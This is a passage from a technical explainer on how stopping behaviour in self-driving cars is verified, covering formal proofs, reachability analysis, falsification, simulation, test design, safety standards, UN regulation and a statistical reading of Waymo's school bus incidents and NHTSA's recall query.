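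If moving with a person trapped underneath is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane, then after possible contact the car should stay still whenever the chance that someone is trapped is above about 0.1%. Remote staff can help, but they can learn little about what is under the car from seeing that the road ahead is clear.

Suppose a car is travelling at 65 mph when it loses its long-range lidar, and its other sensors can see reliably for 60 metres. If it responds in half a second and brakes at 4 m/s², it can stop within that distance only from 45 mph or less. Slowing to that speed at 2 m/s² takes about 4.5 seconds. Stopping in lane would more quickly remove the danger of hitting something ahead, but at night, a driver behind who took 2.5 seconds to respond would need 133 metres to stop. Pulling onto the shoulder is therefore the better choice as long as the remaining sensors can show that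 it is clear.

The car should not start to cross rail tracks until there is room for it on the far side, even if the signals are off and the traffic ahead is moving. If it has already stopped on the tracks, it can move 10 metres in about 3.2 seconds by accelerating at 2 m/s². A minor sensor fault should not prevent it from moving off the tracks.

Two of these cases can occur together if a car stops on the tracks after possible contact with a person. If no train is coming, the car should stay still while the operator asks the railway to stop traffic. If a train is approaching and the car has passengers, moving may do less harm than staying, even if someone might be underneath. Designers have to rank these risks in advance because remote staff may not answer in time.

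## Testing and proving stopping behaviour before release

Every design described so far depends on assumptions about brakes, other road users and perception. Before release, developers have to check that the vehicle stops when those assumptions hold, and measure how often the assumptions fail. This takes several methods, because a mathematical proof covers every case only within a simplified model of the car, and developers can test the real car on a track in only a few cases.

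| Method | What it can establish | What it assumes about perception |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | The car stops in every case that the model allows | The controller learns of each reason to stop in time and in the right place |
| Reachability analysis | The car stops from every state in a chosen starting range | The true state lies in that range |
| Falsification | At least one failure exists | The simulator's errors can happen in reality |
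| Simulation with injected errors | How large an error the car tolerates | The injected errors resemble real ones |
| Replay of recorded drives | What new software detects and how it first reacts | The car stays close to its recorded path |
| Closed-course tests | How the real car behaves in a few staged cases | The staged scene is as hard to perceive as a street |

### A machine-checked proof of stopping

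Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian (2022), in *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic*, proved that a car always stops at or before a critical position, such as the stop line at a red light. They used KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about systems that combine software decisions with continuous physical motion.

Like the Simplex architecture, their design pairs an unverified nominal controller with a simple safety controller. The safety controller passes on the nominal controller's requested acceleration only if the distance to the critical position is at least

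$$vT + \frac{a_n T^2}{2} + \frac{(v + a_n T)^2}{2a_s}.$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $T$ the longest time between two decisions, $a_n$ the maximum acceleration the nominal controller may request and $a_s$ the safety controller's braking rate. If the distance is any shorter, the safety controller brakes at $a_s$. For example, if $T$ is 0.1 seconds, $a_n$ is 2 m/s² and $a_s$ is 7 m/s², the safety controller takes over when a car travelling at 35 mph is less than 19.4 metres from the line.

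The proof shows by induction that the distance left is always at least $v^2/2a_s$, the distance the car needs to stop.

1. The statement is true at the start, by assumption.
2. Each decision keeps it true. If the check passes, the car still has room to stop even after accelerating as hard as it may for $T$ seconds. If the check fails, the car brakes, and the distance it needs shrinks exactly as fast as the distance it has.
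3. When the car reaches the line, the distance left is zero. So $v^2/2a_s$ must also be zero, which means that the car is standing still.

Because the proof uses symbols instead of numbers, it covers every combination of speed, braking rate and cycle time that meets these premises:

- The brakes deliver $a_s$ immediately whenever the safety controller requests it.
- The safety controller makes a decision at least once every $T$ seconds.
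- The nominal controller never requests more acceleration than $a_n$.
- The measured position and speed are correct.
- The car never rolls backwards, which could happen on a steep, slippery road.
- Whenever the system sets a critical position, the car still has at least $v^2/2a_s$ metres in which to stop.

Perception has to satisfy the last premise. With braking at 7 m/s², the system must report the stop line at least 17.4 metres ahead at 35 mph and at least 60 metres ahead at 65 mph. Selvaraj and colleagues formally require this of the component that supplies the critical position, but they don't prove that any real component meets the requirement. If the camera misses a red light, the safety controller receives no stop line, and the car drives through without contradicting the theorem. Other proofs have similar limits. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025),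 for example, excludes starting states in which a crash is already unavoidable.

The work also exposed an error that tests could easily have missed. To make the safety controller less cautious, the researchers replaced the hardest possible acceleration in the formula with the acceleration that the nominal controller had requested. The new formula was wrong if the car braked to a stop before the next decision, because it treated the car as reversing for the rest of the cycle. For a car that travels at 2 m/s, brakes at 3 m/s² and makes one decision a second, the formula gives a stopping distance of 0.57 metres instead of the true 0.67 metres. The safety controller would therefore approve a stop that ended beyond a line 0.6 metres ahead. The researchers also found that the faulty formula would have passed the proof if the model had covered only the end of each full cycle.

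A developer can check some of the proof's assumptions while the car is driving. *Slow Down, Move Over* derives monitors from its proof. These compare successive measurements and detect any change the model does not allow. If the model assumes braking of at least 7 m/s², a braking car should slow by at least 0.7 m/s in a tenth of a second. If it slows by only 0.4 m/s, the road is slippery or the brakes are weak, and the proof no longer applies. Such a monitor can't detect a pedestrian that the perception system has missed, because the car's motion still fits the model.

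A car that never moves can also be proved safe, so *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026), a study of a controller from the open-source driving software Autoware, also proves that some control strategy brings the vehicle to its target. The researchers had to redo existing proofs from scratch because newer releases of the theorem prover KeYmaera X lacked some of the proof steps that the originals used.

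### Extending the proof to pulling over

Stopping on the shoulder involves several manoeuvres, each with its own conditions. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes a program logic that extends RSS to such cases. Its basic statement is

$$[P]\ \alpha\ [Q] : S,$$

which means that if condition $P$ holds when the driving program $\alpha$ starts, the program will finish, $Q$ will be true at the end and $S$ will be true throughout. For a pull-over, $Q$ is that the car has stopped at the chosen place, and $S$ is that it has kept a safe distance from other vehicles.

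*Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) explains how the method splits the pull-over into stages, such as changing to lane 2 and then to lane 3, and works backwards from the goal to find what must be true before each stage. For example, a car travelling at 10 m/s (22 mph) that brakes at 4 m/s² once it is on the shoulder needs 12.5 metres for the last stage. If each lane change takes 3.5 seconds, the two before it need another 70 metres. The car therefore needs a different plan if it is less than 82.5 metres from its stopping place when it begins. It also needs a safe gap in each lane when it gets there.

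*Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) shows that the same logic can handle junctions. But each kind of scenario needs its own rule and proof, and developers have to think of the right conditions. The pull-over rule concerns distances to other vehicles, so it would not have prevented the Cruise car from dragging the pedestrian in San Francisco unless someone had added "nobody is under or against the car" to $P$.

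### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis calculates every state a vehicle could reach from a range of starting states. Suppose a car is travelling at 35 mph when it detects a red light. Engineers know its position to within 0.5 metres and its speed to within 0.5 m/s. The brakes take 0.3 to 0.5 seconds to respond, then slow the car at 6 to 8 m/s², depending on the road.

The highest speed, slowest response and weakest braking together give the furthest position at any moment, and the opposite values give the nearest.

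| Time since detection | Possible positions | Possible speeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | −0.5 to 0.5 m | 15.1 to 16.1 m/s |
| 1 s | 12.6 to 15.9 m | 9.5 to 13.1 m/s |
| 2 s | 18.1 to 26.0 m | 1.5 to 7.1 m/s |
| 3 s | 18.3 to 30.1 m | 0 to 1.1 m/s |
| Stopped | 18.3 to 30.2 m | 0 |

If the stop line is more than 30.2 metres ahead, the car stops before it in every case. If the line is 28 metres ahead, a car simulated with the middle value of each range stops after 23.6 metres and passes the test, but some permitted combinations of values carry the car over the line.

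Engineers can also calculate backwards from the states they want to avoid. Selvaraj and colleagues divide the combinations of position and speed into three regions: those that already violate the rule, those from which the car can no longer avoid a violation, and those from which it can still stop.

For a vehicle that steers among other traffic, the exact set of reachable states is usually too hard to calculate, so programs calculate a larger set that is certain to contain it. The plan is safe if this larger set stays clear of every pedestrian. If it touches one, the danger may be real or may come from the approximation, in which case the car may brake unnecessarily. The analysis also has to include every relevant road user, but it can't calculate where a pedestrian might go if the perception system hasn't reported her.

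### Searching for a failure

In falsification, the tester tries to make the vehicle break a rule, such as stopping before the line. A search program varies the scenario until the rule's robustness value falls below zero, which indicates a violation. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) defines the problem as finding a starting state $x_0$ and an input over time $u$ for which the simulated drive violates the rule. In the paper's vehicle example, the car starts at rest and the search varies only the throttle and brake. Testers often simplify such a search by choosing input values at evenly spaced times and joining them with straight lines.

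Suppose a simulated car is travelling at 35 mph when a light 40 metres ahead turns red. Its brakes take half a second to respond and then slow it as hard as the road allows. The search can vary the road surface and the extra delay before perception reports the red light. The robustness value is the distance left between the front bumper and the stop line when the car stops.

| Run | Braking available | Extra perception delay | Robustness value |
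|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 m/s² (dry) | 0 s | +14.8 m |
| 2 | 7 m/s² (dry) | 0.5 s | +7.0 m |
| 3 | 4 m/s² (wet) | 0 s | +1.8 m |
| 4 | 4 m/s² (wet) | 0.2 s | −1.3 m |

After three runs, the robustness value showed that a delay and a wet road each reduce the margin, so the search combined them. A simple pass or fail would have given the search no guidance until the fourth run. In realistic simulators, the robustness value can jump or have many separate low points, so testers mostly use search methods that don't need its slope.

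A search for collisions alone will miss illegal passes that hurt nobody. Some tools, such as LawBreaker (cited in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, 2025), search for violations of traffic law instead. *ScenicRules* (2026), a driving benchmark with ranked rules, gives each rule a weight and adds up the weights of the rules that a drive violates. In its example, a collision has a weight of $2^3$ and insufficient clearance on the right has a weight of $2^0$, so a drive with both scores 9. If four ranked rules have weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, breaking only the top rule scores 8, which is worse than the 7 for breaking the other three together.

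A failure found by this kind of search is useful only if it could happen and the car could have avoided it. A search with too much freedom will soon produce cases where the light turns red when the car is 5 metres away, too late for it to stop. Testers can prevent this by excluding starting states from which no controller could stop. Finding no failure is weak evidence of safety, because a different search might have found one.

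### Simulation with injected perception errors

Developers can increase one type of perception error until the car fails, instead of searching for any failure. In the red-light example, the car tolerates an extra delay of 0.95 seconds on a dry road but only 0.11 seconds on a wet one.

Developers can estimate how often the car would fail by comparing these limits with the delays of the real perception system. Suppose recorded drives show a delay of more than 0.95 seconds in 1 of every 10,000 approaches, and of more than 0.11 seconds in 1 of every 50. The car would then fail this scenario about once in 10,000 times on a dry road and once in 50 on a wet one. If rain also makes the delays longer, the car would fail more often than that on a wet road, so developers need to measure the delays separately in each condition.

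The injected errors also have to last as long as real ones. For example, a useful school bus test makes the perception system report the lamps as inactive for the whole time a truck blocks the view of them.

Injecting errors into the object list skips the real detector, so developers also need some runs with full sensor simulation. Multi-fidelity testing, the subject of *SimFusion* (2026), combines simulators that differ in detail. A developer might run thousands of scenarios in a simple simulator, then use a detailed one to repeat those with the smallest margins. Simulators can give different results for the same test, so a test that passes narrowly is worth running several times.

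### Replay and closed-course tests

Replaying sensor data from a recorded drive tests new software on real images, including glare and dirt. But the recording contains only what the sensors measured from the original path, and the other road users in it react only to what the original car did.

Suppose a recorded car drove past a school bus at a steady 25 mph, and the new software brakes at 4 m/s². The braking car should be 2 metres behind the recorded one after one second and 8 metres behind after two. By the time it should have stopped, the recorded camera images come from a point nearly 16 metres ahead of it. A vehicle following closely in the recording will also appear to drive through the stopped car.

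Replay can therefore show whether the new software detects the lamps and starts to brake, but not whether the car stays stopped until the bus has finished. Uber's replay of the Tempe crash was informative because its main result, earlier braking, came before the car would have left the recorded path. To test the rest of a stop, developers need a simulator in which other road users respond to the car, and the results depend on how realistically those road users behave.

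Closed-course tests use a car's real brakes, tyres and sensors, and nobody gets hurt if the car fails to stop. A test team can drive into low sun towards a real school bus with its lamps flashing, or pull a child-sized dummy out from behind a van. A few dozen runs are far too few to establish a low failure rate. They are mainly useful for measuring values that the other test methods rely on, such as the delay before the brakes take hold, the braking rate on a wet surface and the distance at which the perception system first detects the lamps. If the brakes take 0.3 seconds to take hold and the simulator was set to 0.1, every simulated stop from 35 mph was about 3 metres too short.

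### A test set for one school bus stop

The table lists eight things that a test team could vary at a school bus stop, and why each matters.

| Factor | Values to test | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | From behind, oncoming, from a side street | The Waymo in Atlanta came from a side street |
| Road | Two lanes, five lanes with a turn lane, separate roadways | A wrong map label can switch the rule off |
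| Lamps | In clear view, in glare, hidden for part of the stop | A hidden signal may look inactive |
| Bus's apparent intention | Staying, about to pull out | This led to recall 25E084 |
| Other traffic | None, a car close behind, cars passing the bus | The car may copy others or give way to them |
| Remote answer | None, correct, wrong | An agent wrongly answered "No" in Austin |
| Speed | 15, 25 and 35 mph | Braking distance grows with the square of speed |
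| Conditions | Dry daylight, rain, night | Grip and visibility change |

Seven factors have three values and one has two, so there are $3^7 \times 2 = 4{,}374$ combinations. A ninth factor with four values, such as how far away the car is when the lamps come on, would raise this to 17,496.

One or two unusual conditions are enough to cause many software failures, so testers often begin with a set of tests that includes every pair of values at least once. Here the L18 array, a standard table from experimental design, does this in 18 tests. Each test covers many pairs. For example, a run with an oncoming car, hidden lamps and a wrong remote answer covers three pairs from those factors alone.

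But 18 tests can't cover every three-way combination. Any three of the three-valued factors have 27 combinations, so the set misses at least nine. The Austin failure on 12 January combined an oncoming approach, a road with a turn lane, other cars passing the bus and a wrong remote answer. The team should therefore add combinations from known incidents by hand. It can then search around the tests with the smallest margins by varying exactly when a truck hides the lamps or the remote answer arrives.

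The test set also needs cases in which the car should drive on, such as when it approaches the bus from the opposite direction on a separate roadway, or when the bus is parked with its lamps off. Each run should check whether the car stopped before the bus, waited for the release condition, and left within a reasonable time afterwards. The third check is needed because a car that stopped and never moved again would pass the other two.

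### Rerunning the tests after a change to prediction

Waymo's school bus recall showed how a change to prediction can make a car leave too early. If the old software judged that a waiting car was blocking the bus in 1 of every 1,000 stops and the new software does so in 1 of every 20, early departures could rise fiftyfold, even if the new predictions are better on average.

Developers should rerun every stopping test through the whole system when they introduce a new prediction model. The planner uses the model's output in almost every decision, so they can't safely pick out only the tests that the new model might affect. If each of the 4,374 tests takes a minute, 100 computers can finish them in about 44 minutes. Track tests are much slower, so developers might repeat only those whose simulated results have changed.

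Engineers should also compare the margins test by test. A car that used to stop 5 metres before the bus and now stops with 0.5 metres of margin still passes, but the engineers need to understand what changed.

A proof can reduce this work only if the change does not affect its assumptions. Selvaraj and colleagues' theorem still holds if a developer replaces the nominal controller. But if new predictions cause the system to remove the stop position behind the bus, the safety controller has no stop position to enforce.

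### ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and UL 4600

ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions, such as a brake controller that fails or a camera computer that restarts while the car approaches a school bus. Developers identify the hazards, set safety goals, derive detailed requirements from those goals and verify each requirement. Selvaraj and colleagues give the example of a goal to always avoid collisions with objects ahead. They point out that nobody can verify such a goal for every situation, so developers have to state the conditions under which it holds.

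ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. For example, perception may mistake dim lamps for unlit ones, or a design may let a prediction override a stop. Uber's software discarded a pedestrian's history whenever it reclassified her. This is the same kind of hazard, because the software did what its designers had specified. For a school bus stop, developers have to look for the conditions that trigger such failures, reduce the risk, and test both known and unfamiliar scenarios.

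UL 4600 requires a safety case, which is a structured argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. To support the claim that the car waits until a school bus has finished loading or unloading, the developer might cite the proof for the braking routine, the test set results and track measurements of lamp detection. The developer also has to explain why the proof's assumptions about perception are reasonable. UL 4600 sets no pass mark for the school bus test, so the outcome depends heavily on how critically an assessor examines the argument.

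### The UN regulation on automated driving systems

The new UN rules also rely on a safety case. A vehicle standards forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) approved them in June 2026 in two legal forms, which share the same technical requirements. Automated vehicles must drive at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must demonstrate safe design and compliance with traffic rules through simulation, track tests and road trials. They also need an audited safety management system, and must monitor and report on their vehicles' performance after release.

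Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* says manufacturers must show that each of these test methods is credible. A June amendment, summarised by the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs in *ADS* (2026), requires them to document the scope and limits of each set of simulation tools. This should make it harder to use a simulator validated on dry roads as evidence about stopping in the rain.

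The session record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) notes that the rules rely less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on safety management, the safety case and monitoring. This allows for different designs and for hazards that a fixed test would omit. But it leaves manufacturers to decide how thoroughly to test behaviour such as stopping for a school bus, and approval authorities to judge whether that testing is sufficient.

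The two legal forms are at different stages. The Global Technical Regulation, under a 1998 agreement, entered the UN's registry on 24 June 2026 after the United States, China, the EU and others voted for it (GlobalAutoRegs). The 1998 agreement does not require countries to recognise one another's approvals. Before the vote, NHTSA (2026) asked for public comments on the draft, including on how the US position could relate to future domestic action. The vote did not by itself create a US approval test for driverless cars.

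The other form, provisionally numbered UN Regulation 185, falls under a 1958 agreement that lets a vehicle made in one member country go on sale in the others without further checks. It is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) received the draft from the agreement's committee on 28 July and gave member countries six months from its notification to object. The regulation will be considered adopted unless more than a fifth of them object. UN News expected it to enter into force about a month after the June vote, but François Guichard, secretary of the UNECE working party, gave January 2027 in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The January date fits the objection period much better.

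## Judging stopping behaviour from the road record

The road record of vehicles in service can help show whether a correction worked. By 17 November 2025, Waymo had updated its vehicles to stay stopped for school buses. A year later, the US regulator said most of the incidents it had identified came after that date, while Waymo pointed to months without a citation. Both statements may be accurate, because neither gives the rate at which the vehicles fail to stop.

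### Recall query RQ26006

NHTSA opened the query on 6 November 2026. In its summary, NHTSA refers to "a large number of reported incidents" in which Waymo vehicles passed school buses that were stopped with red lights flashing or stop arms out. Most of the incidents it identified during its first investigation, PE25013, happened after the remedy date. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that Waymo replied that it had "received no citations since March 2026".

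NHTSA opened the query to assess whether the remedy was adequate and to find out what caused the later incidents. The agency has not found that the remedy failed or that the vehicles have a new defect. The query could lead to a new or wider recall, or NHTSA could close it without one. NHTSA still listed it as open in early December 2026.

NHTSA's statement shows that vehicles kept passing school buses after the update, but "a majority" could mean 51% or 95%. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post about the opening document, reports that the document lists eight citations from Austin and keeps the total confidential.

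Public counts give a rough idea of the missing number. Austin's school district had documented 19 incidents by 20 November 2025. Atlanta's schools had reported six, the latest on 11 November, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). Nearly all of these 25 must have happened before the remedy date. If NHTSA counted them all, it must know of more than 20 later incidents. Yet in late January CBS News reported only "at least four" violations since the update. Either many of the later incidents never became public, or NHTSA did not count some of the earlier ones.

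Waymo's statement concerns citations, and a car can pass a bus without being cited. For example, the first event that Waymo traced to the recalled fault did not lead to a citation. So the later incidents may all have happened before March, or some may have happened since then without a citation.

If these incidents all happened before March, the November update probably achieved little by itself. The faulty software had been in wide use for about nine weeks. About 17 weeks passed between the remedy date and mid-March, perhaps 14 of them with school in session. If those 14 weeks produced more incidents than the earlier nine, the weekly rate fell by about a third at most, which would be a small improvement unless the cars were also meeting many more school buses. Later changes would then be the main reason for the clean record since March.

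### Whether the later incidents had the same cause

Before Waymo's November update, a car could move off because it seemed to be blocking the bus, and the update stopped this. In the Austin incident of 12 January 2026, the car drove on after remote assistance gave it a wrong answer, so the update could have worked as Waymo intended and still not prevented that pass.

NHTSA's December 2025 information request also covers more than the recalled fault. For example, it includes cases where a vehicle passes a bus that is still preparing to load. A count that uses this broader definition can rise even if the recalled fault no longer occurs.

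Some incidents also happened while Waymo was updating its software. The Austin district complained that five happened in November after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to KSL's *Probe reports Waymo self-driving cars illegally passed school buses 19 times in Texas*. But Waymo installed the update gradually between 5 and 17 November, so a car that passed a bus on 10 November may still have had the old version. Investigators need to know which version each car had at the time of each incident.

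### The missing denominator

To find the cars' failure rate, investigators must divide illegal passes by encounters in which a car had to stop for a school bus. The following invented figures show how a remedy could work well even if most incidents came after it.

| | Before the remedy | After the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| School weeks | 9 | 36 |
| Encounters per week | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| Total encounters | 27,000 | 180,000 |
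| Illegal passes | 20 | 30 |
| Passes per 10,000 encounters | 7.4 | 1.7 |

Here 60% of the passes come after the remedy, but the failure rate falls by more than three quarters. If there had been 150 passes after the remedy instead of 30, the failure rate would have risen slightly, and NHTSA's statement about a majority would still be true.

Miles driven are a poor measure of how often a car encounters a school bus, because school buses run for only a few hours on school days. A car driving at night or in July adds miles but will almost never meet one. A summer without violations is therefore weak evidence that the cars stop when they should, and several of the months since March fell in the summer holidays.

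Fleet growth raises the number of incidents even if the cars behave as before. NHTSA estimated the fleet at 2,000 vehicles when it opened its first investigation, and the recall two months later covered 3,067. Ecolo Auto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées aux autobus scolaires* (2026) reports that the new query covers 2,895 vehicles, nearly three quarters of those Waymo owns, so its results may not include passes by the rest. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) links to reports that Waymo plans a fleet of 20,000, about five times its present size. At the same failure rate, that fleet would pass about five times as many stopped school buses.

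Operating hours also affect the number of violations. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school buses* (2025) reports that the Austin district asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. The district said Waymo refused. If Waymo had agreed, violations would have fallen sharply without any improvement in the software.

### Bus cameras and reporting bias

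Austin's record is unusually detailed because cameras on its buses film passing vehicles. According to Education Week (2026), these cameras recorded the district's 23 incidents, which the district reported to the police. In a city without such cameras, the same behaviour might leave no record unless a bystander films it or Waymo finds it in its logs. Differences in reported incidents between cities therefore partly reflect how many buses have cameras.

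Reporting can also change over time. After the first videos appeared in September 2025, school staff, journalists and Waymo's engineers had more reason to look for violations. Closer scrutiny would make the later period look worse than the earlier one.

A comparison within Austin avoids some of these problems because the cameras were already in use before the update. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses* (2025) reports that Waymo cars there averaged 1.5 violations a week up to 20 November. There were perhaps six and a half school weeks between the remedy date and 23 January, so at the old rate the cars would have committed about ten more. The reported count is "at least four". If it was exactly four, the old rate would produce a count that low only about 3% of the time. This suggests that the cars' behaviour in Austin improved, though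 the true number could be higher. It also makes NHTSA's majority more puzzling, and only the confidential data can show where and when the other incidents happened.

### The comparison with human drivers

In December 2025, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the update had brought performance around school buses "to a level better than human drivers". In January he repeated the claim and said the cars safely handled "thousands" of school bus encounters a week nationwide. He also congratulated the Austin district on reducing violations by human drivers from more than 10,000 a year.

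The 10,000 figure shows that human drivers in Austin often broke this law and that Waymo's cars committed a small share of all violations. It doesn't show which group was more likely to stop, because human drivers far outnumber Waymo's cars. At 1.5 violations a week, Waymo's cars would commit about 54 in a 36-week school year, or roughly 0.5% of the human total. Their failure rate would be lower than the human rate only if they made up more than about 0.5% of the vehicles that had to stop for a bus.

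Waymo's share of those encounters in Austin would therefore resolve much of the disagreement, but neither side gives it in these statements. The national figure of "thousands" cannot replace it because the 10,000 violations come from one city. Waymo also says the human total has fallen. If it were now 5,000, the break-even share would double to about 1.1%.

A fair comparison would also match the situations. Most drivers behind the bus on a two-lane road have little choice but to stop, while an oncoming driver on a five-lane road may not know that the law applies. On 12 January, five human-driven vehicles passed the same bus as the Waymo, which suggests violations are common on that road. But investigators examined that stop because a Waymo had failed there, so the count can't show how often human drivers typically fail to stop.

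Recall report 25E084 says that before deciding on the recall, Waymo's Safety Board reviewed information on how often human drivers pass school buses, but it gives none of those rates. Even a sound comparison with the average driver would leave open the policy question of whether matching that average is good enough, because it includes people who are distracted or don't know the law.

### The rule of three

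Suppose a car has a probability $p$ of failing at each encounter, and the encounters are independent. The chance of no failures in $n$ encounters is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

This is the rule of three, where $3/n$ is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. To show a rate below 1 in 100,000, a developer needs about 300,000 encounters without a failure. If the fleet has 5,000 encounters a week, that takes 60 school weeks, or more than a year and a half of calendar time.

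A few failures raise the requirement considerably.

| Failures observed | Encounters needed to show a rate below 1 in 100,000 | School weeks at 5,000 a week |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 60 |
| 1 | 474,000 | 95 |
| 2 | 630,000 | 126 |
| 5 | 1,051,000 | 210 |

When Waymo's Peña first claimed that the update had made the cars better than human drivers, the whole fleet had been running it for less than three weeks, including Thanksgiving week. At 5,000 encounters a week, that is about 10,000. By the rule, even a perfect record would have shown only that the failure rate was below about 1 in 3,300.

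The period since March is more informative. Suppose it contained 22 school weeks, or 110,000 encounters. If the cars passed no buses illegally, the upper bound on the rate of illegal passes is about 1 in 37,000 encounters. But if only a quarter of illegal passes lead to a citation, a record with no citations gives a bound of about 1 in 9,000.

The calculation also assumes that the encounters represent the conditions in which the cars will drive. A hundred thousand successful stops on wide, sunny roads are weak evidence that a car will stop when it should on a side street at dusk.

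### When a software change restarts the count

The rule of three applies only if the system stays the same. A new release may behave differently, as Waymo's August 2025 release did around school buses. A clean record from before that release would have been no evidence of how cars running it would behave.

If a developer releases new driving software every six weeks and records 5,000 encounters a week, each version has only about 30,000 encounters. With no failures, that gives an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 on the failure rate, so the developer could never show a rate below 1 in 100,000 from one version's road record.

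A change that affects only, say, the passenger's screen shouldn't require discarding all earlier evidence. The developer can keep some of the old record by showing that the new version makes the same decisions in a large set of recorded and simulated school bus stops. Changes to perception, prediction, planning or remote assistance need much stronger evidence, because each can alter when the car drives on.

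A larger fleet shortens the wait. With 25,000 encounters a week, it would reach 300,000 in 12 weeks. But vehicles running a faulty release would also meet more school buses before anyone noticed the fault, so it makes sense to install each version on a small part of the fleet first.

### Overall crash rates and compliance with one rule

Waymo defends its safety record mainly with crash statistics. The company claims 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer with pedestrian injuries than human drivers, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). NPR adds that analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that Waymo's cars are safer.

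The best argument for relying on crash rates is that they measure actual harm from every cause. If driverless cars prevent hundreds of injuries in other situations, taking them off the road over a violation that has injured nobody could leave more people hurt. A company's cars could also obey every traffic law and still crash often, for example by braking too hard.

But collisions at school buses are too rare for a crash rate to reveal a problem. If 1 in 10,000 illegal passes hits a child, a fleet that commits 50 a year would hit one child every 200 years on average. Even at 500 a year, it would probably go a decade without a collision. Meanwhile, children learn to cross expecting traffic to stay stopped. Measuring compliance with the rule reveals the danger years before the crash record could, and it gives engineers a specific fault to correct.

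Crash rates are therefore a better guide than compliance to whether a service should operate at all, but a worse guide to whether it needs a correction or a restriction near schools. A 91% reduction in serious crashes does not justify leaving a known school bus fault uncorrected.

### Data an assessor should request

NHTSA's information request to Waymo is a good model. The agency asked how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, which is close to the missing denominator needed to calculate a failure rate. That count could include buses parked with their lights off, so an assessor should ask specifically for encounters in which the law required the car to stop.

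| Data to request | Reason |
|---|---|
| Encounters with a duty to stop, by week, city, road type and software version | Gives the denominator and allows like-for-like comparisons |
| Every illegal pass, with or without a citation, listed once | NHTSA told Waymo to count several reports of one incident separately, so report totals can be higher than incident totals |
| The cause of each pass and the software version in the car | Separates a returning fault from a new one |
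| Remote assistance questions, answers and times | Identifies passes that followed wrong advice |
| Changes in operating hours and areas | Shows whether the cars simply met fewer buses |
| Video from 30 seconds before each pass to 30 seconds after | Lets the assessor check the company's classification |
| Human violations and total traffic at the same stops | Allows a fair comparison with human drivers |

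The assessor shouldn't rely only on the cars' own logs, because a car that never recognises a school bus may log neither an encounter nor a failure. School districts could supply the times and places at which their buses extended the stop arm, for the assessor to match against the cars' positions.

Comparing two independent lists of violations also gives an estimate of how many are missing from both. Suppose the developer finds 20 passes in its logs, the district finds 15 on its cameras, and 10 appear on both lists. The developer has found 10 of the district's 15, or two thirds. If its 20 passes are also two thirds of all passes, the true total is about 30, five more than the 25 on the combined lists. The estimate will be too low if the same passes tend to be missing from both lists, such as those in the dark.
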